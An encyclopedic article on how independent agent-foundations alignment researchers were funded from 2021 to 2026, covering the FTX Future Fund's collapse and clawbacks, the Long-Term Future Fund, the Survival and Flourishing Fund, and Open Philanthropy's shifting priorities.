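# Funding shocks and independent careers in alignment theory

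## How independent alignment theorists came to live on grants

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Agent foundations, one of its most abstract branches, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are, how they reason about themselves and when people can trust them. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers in this branch have no employer and live on short grants from a few philanthropic funders. Between 2022 and 2026, one of the four main funders collapsed, another changed its priorities and a third closed.

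### What agent foundations asks

The programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published its research agenda in December 2014. MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting, according to a later note in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The research starts from a gap in the theory of rational choice, whose standard models place the agent outside the world it acts on, as a player is outside a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is inside its world, as any real machine is. Such an agent is smaller than the world it has to model, is made of the same material, and can alter its own parts.

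One question in alignment theory is when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its safety properties. For goals, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current goal. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a reactor cool, and it could swap that goal for one it has already met. The swap would look perfect if the machine judged it by the new goal, but it uses its current goal and foresees that the reactor would overheat, so it leaves the goal alone.

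An agent's reasoning is harder to secure than its goals. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that an agent cannot check every move of a smarter successor in advance, since a successor whose every move it could predict would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and the natural argument for doing so is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent reasons soundly. This argument fails for agents that rely on formal proof. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P (□(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "is provable"). An agent that could prove its own proofs reliable for every P could therefore prove every P, including false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and Soares and Fallenstein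 could report only partial solutions.

Few institutions had a reason to pay for such work. Soares and Fallenstein had deliberately picked "uncrowded" problems, ones that lacked an active research community and that ordinary AI research might never solve, so there were no established departments to hire people to work on them. Everitt and colleagues worked at the Australian National University, but the method does not fit neatly into any one discipline. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, describes days of reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems about powerful agents, a real-world phenomenon that does not exist yet and so allows no experiments. A mathematics department may find the definitions too unsettled, and an AI laboratory may have no experiments to run. One critic replied under Altair's essay that experiments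 are what tie mathematics to reality. If the field is only an attractive branch of near-mathematics, the critic asked, "why should anyone give you any money or status"?

Salaried posts for junior theorists were scarcer still. The careers guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as places that paid people to carry out other people's experimental projects. For theory, the guide's author knew of such jobs only at the Alignment Research Center. Other theorists had to propose and lead their own research, whether in industry, a nonprofit, a university or alone. A doctorate helped but was not essential. In April 2022 the guide's author could name ten people without one who were leading alignment research and seemed clearly worth funding.

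### Grants in place of a salary

An independent researcher sets their own research agenda and lives on grants or donations instead of a salary from a university, laboratory or institute. A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated piece of work, usually over a fixed term. It doesn't have to be repaid, and the funder doesn't promise another. Independent researchers therefore need to track their runway, which is the number of months they can keep working on the money they already have. Someone with $30,000 and costs of $5,000 a month has six months of runway. A funding gap is a period when one grant has ended and no other has begun.

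Whether a researcher gets another grant depends partly on their work and partly on the funding bar, the expected value below which a funder rejects applications. A funder that loses half its income, or receives twice as many good applications, has to raise the bar. It then rejects proposals it would have funded a year earlier, although it thinks no less of them. To the applicant, such a rejection can look the same as one from a funder that no longer believes in the research.

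Some grants go through intermediaries. Many donors prefer or need to give to a registered charity, so an individual or project may use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the grant on their behalf. For instance, a 2025 entry in a table of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants preserved by Longterm Wiki gives $79,000 to a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network and names Ashgro as the receiving charity. A regrantor, by contrast, is a person who chooses whom to fund from a budget that a funder provides.

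Finally, grantees can lose money they have already been paid. When a donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate, which collects the donor's remaining assets for creditors, may demand grants back. A researcher can face such a demand, called a clawback, long after spending the grant on rent.

### The four main funders

The most important funder for individuals was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It started in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety, and specialised in small grants, many of them to individuals, who could apply at any time without an introduction. It was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-financed funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (Parikh, 2026), the fund deliberately relied largely on part-time grantmakers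 who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* calls it a "virtual fund". SFF organises the applications and their evaluation, and donors decide where to give. Grant amounts are calculated through the S-Process, in which several evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each project and an algorithm combines their estimates. Twelve people advised Tallinn through this process in the second half of 2024, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF expected to distribute between $8 million and $12 million in its November 2021 round. Its past support had gone to charities and to researchers with a university affiliation, according to *The Survival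 and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021). A theorist who had no university affiliation and did not work through a charity was likely to need a fiscal sponsor.

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which it had supported since 2015. Its money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

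The FTX Future Fund arrived last, financed primarily by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and allowed for as much as $1 billion. The lower figure alone was roughly ten times the SFF round of a few months before, though the fund meant to spread it over biosecurity, economic growth and other areas as well as AI. Beckstead confirmed that individual professionals could apply directly, and the first open call drew about 1,700 applications. The fund also invited 21 regrantors. According to its announcement of the regranting programme, they typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars each to spend within about six months.

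### The arrangement at its best

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021), written before the Future Fund existed, gives the most appealing description of this life. John Wentworth was a 29-year-old theorist who chose his own problems and would make about $90,000 that year. He published most of his work on LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment discussion takes place. A grant application took him about a day, and a decision usually came in about a month. The LTFF, which he considered the best grantmaker for this kind of research, was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. He told postgraduates and adjunct professors with the right skills that they could probably earn more as independents than in their current jobs, and he thought a field without settled methods suited people who were not tied to anyone else's agenda.

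Fast grant decisions mattered nearly as much as the money. If a decision takes a month, a researcher with enough money for three months can apply, be rejected, and still have time to apply elsewhere.

It took applicants longer to get to the point where they could write an application in a day. Wentworth passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, of what usually won a grant for alignment research. A few applicants succeeded through the application alone, by showing that they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy for working on it. Habryka found this rare, and wished that people would write as though they were emailing him their plans. Others had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted. Most newcomers had no such reference, so Wentworth recommended that they show the same understanding and strategy in public writing, such as posts and comments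 on LessWrong.

In that writing, applicants had to answer two questions that Wentworth took from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers did get paid. But developing those answers took time. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019, after trying several other things. He thought someone with his background who knew from the outset what they wanted might need only a few months. Even on that estimate, newcomers had to read and write for a few months before any grant arrived, which favoured people with savings or an undemanding job.

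The grant system had also worked for Wentworth himself. He had received several LTFF grants and knew some of the people who made the decisions, though he warned that his advice was speculative and not endorsed by the fund. But a commenter under his post recalled that the LTFF had rejected their application, which was then passed along until another source offered a grant a few months later. The story supports Wentworth's picture of a field with money to spare, but the offer took months, and the commenter had been doing alignment research as a hobby alongside a full-time job.

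The lack of bureaucracy that Wentworth described also meant that an independent theorist's income depended on the confidence of a handful of part-time fund managers and the donors behind them. A university post, by contrast, survives a change of dean. Parikh later judged that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This dependence was comfortable as long as funders had more money than good projects.

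### Main events, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Wentworth describes independent research as well paid, quick to fund and short of applicants.
- 28 February 2022: the FTX Future Fund launches.
- November 2022: FTX collapses, and the Future Fund with it.
- July 2023: Wentworth reports that alignment funders are now mostly short of money, not of projects.
- Late 2023: Open Philanthropy is replacing its direct support for the LTFF with matching of other donors' gifts.
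- 2024: MIRI closes its agent foundations team.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 2026: Habryka starts Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors fund projects through the S-Process.
- 11 August 2026: the LTFF announces its closure, and EA Funds launches a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the date recorded in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

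## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, November 2022

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Its budget was far larger than independent researchers were used to, and it often approved a grant within three days, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had taken about a month. It failed because the money behind it had come from a fraud, not because anyone had judged its grantees' research to be poor.

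### Three routes to a grant

The FTX Future Fund (2022) described its methods in a public update that June. By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its open call ran for three weeks from 28 February, and staff funded 69 of the applications, or 4%. Proposals that fitted the fund's priorities did better, but only 18% got money even among the fifth of applications that first reviewers thought worth fairly close consideration. Staff found the call took too much of their time, and they had no plans to repeat it soon.

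The Future Fund's staff preferred regranting, in which regrantors recommended grants and staff checked them for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. Staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. By April the programme had grown from 21 regrantors to more than 100. A few had budgets in the millions, but many had closer to $100,000. The fund paid regrantors for this work, based partly on whether it later funded the projects they had started. By June, more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more.

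Staff also picked 25 grants and investments themselves. These accounted for more than half of the money, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants.

| Route | Grants and investments | Amount | For AI | Under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 ($11 million) | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 ($5 million) | 6 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 ($4 million) | 3 |
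| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 ($20 million) | 119 |

The fund rounded its amounts, so they do not add up exactly. The last two figures in the staff row are the totals minus the other routes.

About 15% of the fund's money went to AI. The fund did not publish a total for individuals. The closest substitute is the total for grants under $50,000, although some of these paid for prizes and some individuals received more. These 119 grants made up 45% of all grants but totaled only $2 million. Regrantors made 110 of them, so a researcher without an institution usually had to know a regrantor or be noticed by one.

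Researchers who received funding got generous terms. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, or $12,500 a month. A year earlier, John Wentworth had expected about $7,500 a month.

### Why the published totals differ

The $100 million figure in some accounts is the fund's minimum target for its first year. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) reports both that target and the $132 million that the fund said it had awarded by June.

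By 1 September 2022, Future Fund staff had committed more than $160 million and regrantors more than $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). The best estimate of the fund's total commitments shortly before its collapse is therefore about $210 million, though some of that money never reached the grantees.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item that relays figures from *The New York Times*, reports that FTX as a whole gave or promised more than $530 million to AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, an AI company. For a theorist looking for a salary, only the Future Fund's money mattered. The same item reports that the fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety, which is plausible growth from the $20 million it reported for AI in June.

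### Theorists of agency in the grant records

Few of the fund's published grants went to agent foundations. *FTX grants*, a July 2022 copy of its public lists, has 112 entries, and only one mentions the field. That entry is a $200,000 regrant to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy for one and a half to three years. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents from the theory of how machines learn. ALTER also received $320,000 for its general work, which included finding academic researchers for AI safety.

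The largest grant for theory, $1.5 million, went to Cornell University for Lionel Levine, a professor in its mathematics department, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Among people listed under their own names, Kwa and David Xu, who received $50,000 for six months, were to do research on "AI safety", and Andi Peng and Aaron Scher were to work on "AI alignment". The descriptions give no further detail, so they don't show whether any of the four worked on agency.

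The list is also least complete for small grants, the kind that independent theorists were most likely to receive. It contains 14 awards of less than $50,000, whereas the fund had made 119 of that size by June, so a theorist with a small regrant could easily be missing. It also omits a $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the only organisation that the 2022 careers guide identified as hiring junior theorists.

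Theorists also depended on the fund indirectly. It awarded $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran LessWrong, the field's meeting place.

### The team resigns

In November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

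The Future Fund's five staff and advisers resigned before the bankruptcy filing. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund. They warned that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity, since they no longer had authority over the money.

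Sources give different dates for the Future Fund team's resignation. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) gives 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. But Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported shortly after 8 a.m. New York time on Friday 11 November that the team had resigned on Thursday. The team's statement says they resigned "earlier today". The resignation therefore took place on 10 November in the United States. Time zones probably explain the other date, since a statement published in the evening in the United States would be dated the next day in Europe.

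### What grantees lost

Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, told Reuters that he had to drop out after his FTX funding fell through. Grantees with binding agreements could file claims in the bankruptcy, but as unsecured creditors they had no assurance of being paid, and no prospect of being paid soon enough to cover living expenses.

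Others had the money and stopped spending it. *Clawbacks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised grantees not to spend FTX money while the legal position was unclear. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, describes her case in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. She had received two grants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts, and had about a fifth of the money left when the rumours began. She dropped the project at once, which she writes was easy because freelancers move between clients and keep savings for the months without any. A researcher whose only income was the grant could lose their runway with the same sum still in the bank, because they no longer dared to spend it.

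ARC decided to return its $1.25 million grant, explaining in *Funding from FTX* (ARC, 2022) that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the sum aside and by 2024 had returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant to ARC of the same amount in November 2022, for general support over two years. It does not mention FTX, so the match may be a coincidence. ARC acknowledged that the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants and had poorer prospects of raising more.

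The hardest losses to count are the grants that nobody had yet awarded. Elizabeth knew someone who had left a job and moved to another country, assuming FTX money would always be there, and then had to pay to move home and start again. Elizabeth thought the decision would have been foolish even without the fraud. But the fund had given people some reason for optimism. In June its staff guessed that the regranting programme should continue in some form, and by September regrantors had committed only about half of the more than $100 million set aside for them.

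Short grants made this loss more common. Kwa's three-month grant dates from June at the latest, so if he started promptly he would have finished before the collapse. Someone in that position had nothing to repay and had been promised no further money, but they had lost the funder most likely to renew their grant. They would not appear on any list of unpaid grants.

### How clawback works for a small grantee

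US bankruptcy law allows two main kinds of clawback, and neither requires the recipient to have done anything wrong. A preference claim, the easier one to bring, covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, a period that began in mid-August 2022 for FTX. It exists to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. A fraudulent transfer claim can reach back two years, and can succeed without any intent to defraud if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money. This test is a problem for theorists because six months of work on self-trust in formal systems gives FTX's creditors nothing they can sell, though it may be valuable to the world.

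A researcher who received $40,000 in June 2022, for example, would have been paid outside the 90 days but inside the two years. To win in court, the estate would have to show that FTX was already insolvent or meant to cheat its creditors. The researcher might also have a defence if the money had come through FTX's foundation, which was not among the bankrupt companies. The law allows an estate to pursue money through an intermediary, but it protects a later recipient who gave value in good faith without knowing of the problem. It was uncertain whether research counted as value. The researcher could be fairly sure that a demand letter would cost the estate almost nothing to send, and that fighting a lawsuit could cost more than the grant.

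Molly, who worked in Open Philanthropy's legal team, writes in *FTX Examiner Report* that the estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first, then the medium-sized ones, and finally hired a smaller law firm to pursue some of the rest. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, and concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. But Molly knew of many grantees who had received clawback letters over grants of less than $50,000, and she could not tell what cutoff the lawyers used.

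Most individuals had to wait for the deadline. The estate had two years to sue, and Molly (2025) reported in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* that it appeared not to have asked for more time. From November 2024, grantees should have been safe in the United States unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter did not extend it. Tyrone-Jay Barugh, a grantee subject to New Zealand law, commented on the post that the limit there was six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel over a small grant. Another commenter questioned whether foreign time limits applied at all.

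For small grantees, the main harm from clawback was two years of uncertainty. Elizabeth received one email supposedly from the estate, took it for a scam and heard nothing more. After the deadline passed, she decided on moral grounds to return the remaining $6,000 or so. She wrote to the estate for months without an answer, and planned to give the money to a food charity instead.

### Emergency funding

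The first offer of help came three days after the resignation, when the nonprofit Nonlinear published *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022). It invited Future Fund grantees to apply for bridge funding of less than $10,000 each, using a form that took under ten minutes. The money came from Nonlinear's founders and other private donors. Nonlinear described the budget as small and announced no total. At the rate of Kwa's grant, $10,000 would have lasted less than a month, though someone living cheaply might have stretched it to two or three. Nonlinear later closed applications and directed people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

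Open Philanthropy could offer far more, but it was reconsidering its own spending. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a temporary pause on most new grants aimed at the long-term future, with exceptions for urgent requests. On 16 November it opened an emergency call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, to three groups: people who had not received money the fund had promised, people who wanted to set FTX money aside to return it, and people whose funding had suffered in other ways. Someone who had expected a regrant could apply, so the call covered at least some funding that applicants had hoped for but had not been promised.

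Open Philanthropy held applicants to its ordinary test of cost-effectiveness, although it intended to give some weight to stability and continuity. It expected its funding bar to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable share of applications. Losing Future Fund money did not reflect on a grantee's research, but a grantee whom Open Philanthropy then rejected might not know whether the reason was the higher bar or doubts about the research. Displaced grantees who applied elsewhere in 2023 entered grant rounds that were already oversubscribed.

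A forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy would offer grantees a guarantee against clawback, which might have freed them to spend their grants. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer one. Another user pointed out that a bankruptcy estate has more reason to sue a poor researcher if a wealthy foundation has promised to pay.

Open Philanthropy later reported that it had recommended $753,162 for the "career transition plans" of individual Future Fund grantees. Other pages list the emergency call's grants to organisations and many other recipients. One of these, $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research led by Professor Tom Goldstein on how neural networks generalise, was nearly half the total for individuals' transitions. At $50,000 each, the transition money would have supported about 15 people.

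The career transitions that Open Philanthropy funded could have been into AI safety as well as out of it. The Future Fund had used the heading "talent development and career transition" for grants that included Kwa's three months of research and Peng's four, and Open Philanthropy placed the money under its aim of "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks. It did not publish the recipients' names or say what they moved on to.

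Unlike a renewal, though, a transition grant pays for someone to reach their next position. Theorists usually have so few options that this position might well be a job on someone else's project. The researcher would then be better off, but their own line of work would have stopped without any funder deciding against it. An award like Goldstein's would have been more useful to someone who wanted to continue with the same problem for another two years, but that award went to a university.

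## Open Philanthropy's priorities and the individual theorist

Open Philanthropy's emergency grants in 2022 reached some people who worked alone, but most of its AI safety money went to organisations. Even theorists who never applied to it depended on it, because it supplied a large part of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget and any organisation it turned down could compete with them for smaller funders' money.

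### Large grants and small ones

In July 2023, a participant in an online discussion among alignment researchers compared what Open Philanthropy and the LTFF had given to AI safety in 2022.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Mean grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The contributor thought that a large grant and a small one probably take a similar amount of administrative work. If so, a funder with few evaluators can give away far more by considering large requests. Open Philanthropy would have needed to make more than 1,800 grants of the LTFF's average size to spend $70 million. A well-known organisation is also easier to trust with money. The contributor therefore suspected that an organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual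 could get $10,000 from the LTFF.

Larger grants take somewhat more work to evaluate. In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), staff expected to decide on small grants after some written information and a short video call, and to discuss larger ones further. But a large grant still takes less work per dollar as long as the work grows more slowly than the sum. A request for thirty times as much money would lose this advantage only if it took thirty times as long to assess.

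Another participant replied that grantmakers distinguish between people they know and people they don't, whether or not those people have an organisation. The first contributor answered that organisations are better known, since they publish more and can run events. The other participant thought the causation ran the other way, because somebody has to raise money before an organisation exists. On this account, people whom funders already know go on to found organisations, while a stranger has a better chance of getting a small grant to work alone. The grant totals are consistent with both accounts, which differ most over someone like John Wentworth, whom the funders knew well but who needed little more than one salary.

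The contributor also estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the LTFF's money, under an arrangement that Open Philanthropy would soon end. Someone with a $19,000 LTFF grant could therefore be living partly on Open Philanthropy's money without ever dealing with its staff.

### A higher bar, then a shortage of grantmakers

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had more projects to choose from and less money to give them. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that a higher funding bar had replaced the pause on most new grants aimed at the long-term future. Besides the loss of FTX money, he had pointed to Meta's falling share price and a growing number of people seeking support.

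To set the bar, staff ranked past grants by Open Philanthropy and the FTX funders and sorted them into tiers. They assumed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to long-term causes, and estimated how much they could spend each year if that money had to last 20 to 50 years. They then checked which past grants various budgets would have covered and chose a bar, relying a good deal on intuition. They would fund everything in tier 4 or above, and some of tier 5 under certain conditions. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual and meant to give organisations time to plan.

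Open Philanthropy was also short of grantmakers. Its staff told one researcher at a 2023 conference that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough, and by 2024 this was clearly a problem. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research that year, a pace that its head, Alexander Berger, later judged too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with the returns on earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy looked for an experienced outsider to run the technical programme but failed to find one, and Peter Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024.

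Berger favoured spending more because he expected technical grants to achieve more as AI models became capable enough for researchers to test predicted risks on them. This argument also favoured experiments, and it offered little to a theorist working on agents that do not exist yet. Roughly half of the 2024 money went to benchmarks, which measure what AI agents can do.

### Good Ventures leaves some causes

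In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Berger had put Open Philanthropy's giving in 2023 at more than $750 million, and 5% of that would be about $38 million. A cut well below that amount could still exceed everything the LTFF spent on AI safety in 2022.

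Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly. Each new cause took time and energy from its leaders, who wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. It planned to keep increasing its total giving, and said its decision to stop funding some grantees did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

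Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes. Berger said that Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds could have moral standing, a field his staff had hoped to enter. A forum user who tried to reconstruct the list named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and, with less confidence, gene editing. Another reply said that some of the affected areas were in AI but did not specify them.

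On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had relaxed some of these limits. Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of large questions about humanity's future. Open Philanthropy did not think this would change much in practice, since it was already working more with other donors.

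Foundational theory appears in none of these accounts, and Open Philanthropy invited proposals on the nature of agency in early 2025, months before Good Ventures relaxed its limits. Good Ventures had therefore almost certainly not dropped the subject. Individual theorists might still have become harder to fund because of the people and institutions around them.

### Habryka's charge and the replies

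Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that this was happening. He had a stake in it, since Open Philanthropy had declined to support his grantmaking projects and would no longer fund Lightcone. He suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not value the dropped areas and were especially wary of anything odd enough to harm their reputation.

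Habryka's more serious charge was that Good Ventures had excluded people and associations as well as topics. He said that an organisation doing good work on AI safety could lose all its support because it also worked on something Good Ventures disliked, and that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this to him. He listed MIRI and the LTFF among the organisations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding, and said he would be very surprised if Wentworth's work could. He also doubted that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, could get funding for the work they thought most important. If he was right, the policy affected several of the best-known theorists of agency. But he described his comments as partly speculative, and he gave only his own judgement about these theorists, without citing any rejected applications.

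Moskovitz replied and asked readers to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He called PR risk "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He was also concerned about "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he considered scarcer than money. He conceded that the cuts had been blunt, writing that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" because he could not know every grantee. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and includes many agent foundations researchers. Moskovitz wrote that he didn't "want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to have positive expected value.

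That last remark matters for interpreting a rejection. Better work might lift a researcher above a funding bar, but it would not have helped one whose community the donor no longer wanted to be held responsible for.

Berger apologised to the affected grantees and agreed that his staff would face more constraints. He called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. Habryka predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but said that "huge" was a judgement call. He also said that Open Philanthropy was still willing to work with other donors in the areas it had dropped, and was looking for such donors.

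One critic of Habryka's account had a simpler explanation, that Open Philanthropy was making few technical AI safety grants of any kind because it had too few grantmakers. Its website listed only two for that area. Berger's later account of failed hiring supports this, and the shortage may be enough to explain why a lone theorist heard nothing. But it doesn't explain why an organisation would lose support for work that Good Ventures still wanted to fund. On that point, Moskovitz's own statements support Habryka's charge better than any evidence Habryka could cite.

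To solve this problem, a forum user suggested that Good Ventures give one large sum to a legally independent regranting organisation and disclaim its decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold the original donor responsible. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. A donor who reasons this way has to care about even the smallest grants that a regrantor makes with his money.

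Habryka described another way Open Philanthropy affected people it did not fund. The Alignment Research Center and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had mostly avoided its money because of conflicts of interest. They raised funds elsewhere and, he said, took a very large share of what other donors had to give.

### Older doubts about the research

Open Philanthropy had doubts about agent foundations long before these disputes. In 2016 it examined five recent papers and results that MIRI had selected as noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a reasoner that cannot compute a very distant digit of π should presumably give a one-in-ten chance that the digit is a 7. The fifth was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

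Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer, while a draft by Kosoy divided opinion. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

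MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If so, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress. The prediction does not affect the separate judgement, which Open Philanthropy called tentative, that the agenda mattered less than other research.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic. Traditional funders were also unlikely to support MIRI, whose unusual approach added variety to a small field. Open Philanthropy gave some of the money to recognise MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem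 and the time its staff had given to the review.

A year later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given its advisers' views as a whole, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

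Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more grants, $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) and $7,703,750 in April 2020 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). It saw the arguments for and against the 2020 grant much as it had before, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but this overstates what Open Philanthropy paid for agent foundations, because MIRI also did other research and received the later grants as general support. Still, for several years Open Philanthropy supported research it doubted, because it took its own uncertainty seriously.

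### What the recent calls offer

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months in its 2025 call for technical proposals, with more available if enough good applications arrived. The call covered 21 research areas, with conditions for each. Staff marked their favourite areas and warned of a high bar in three others. Theorists could apply under at least four headings.

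| Topic | Bar | Conditions or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings | Favourite, especially for strong theorists | Ideally, estimates that researchers can check by sampling |
| Why training leads neural networks to generalise as they do | Ordinary | Assumptions that hold for real networks |
| The nature of agency | High | A record of progress on hard philosophical problems; ideally, links to experiments |
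| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High | A strong research record and a case that the problem is tractable |

The section on agency covers much of agent foundations, including how to recognise an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI's goals can be separated from its beliefs. Staff set a high bar for proposals in this area because they thought the topic had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. They advised applicants to pick another area if they had a choice.

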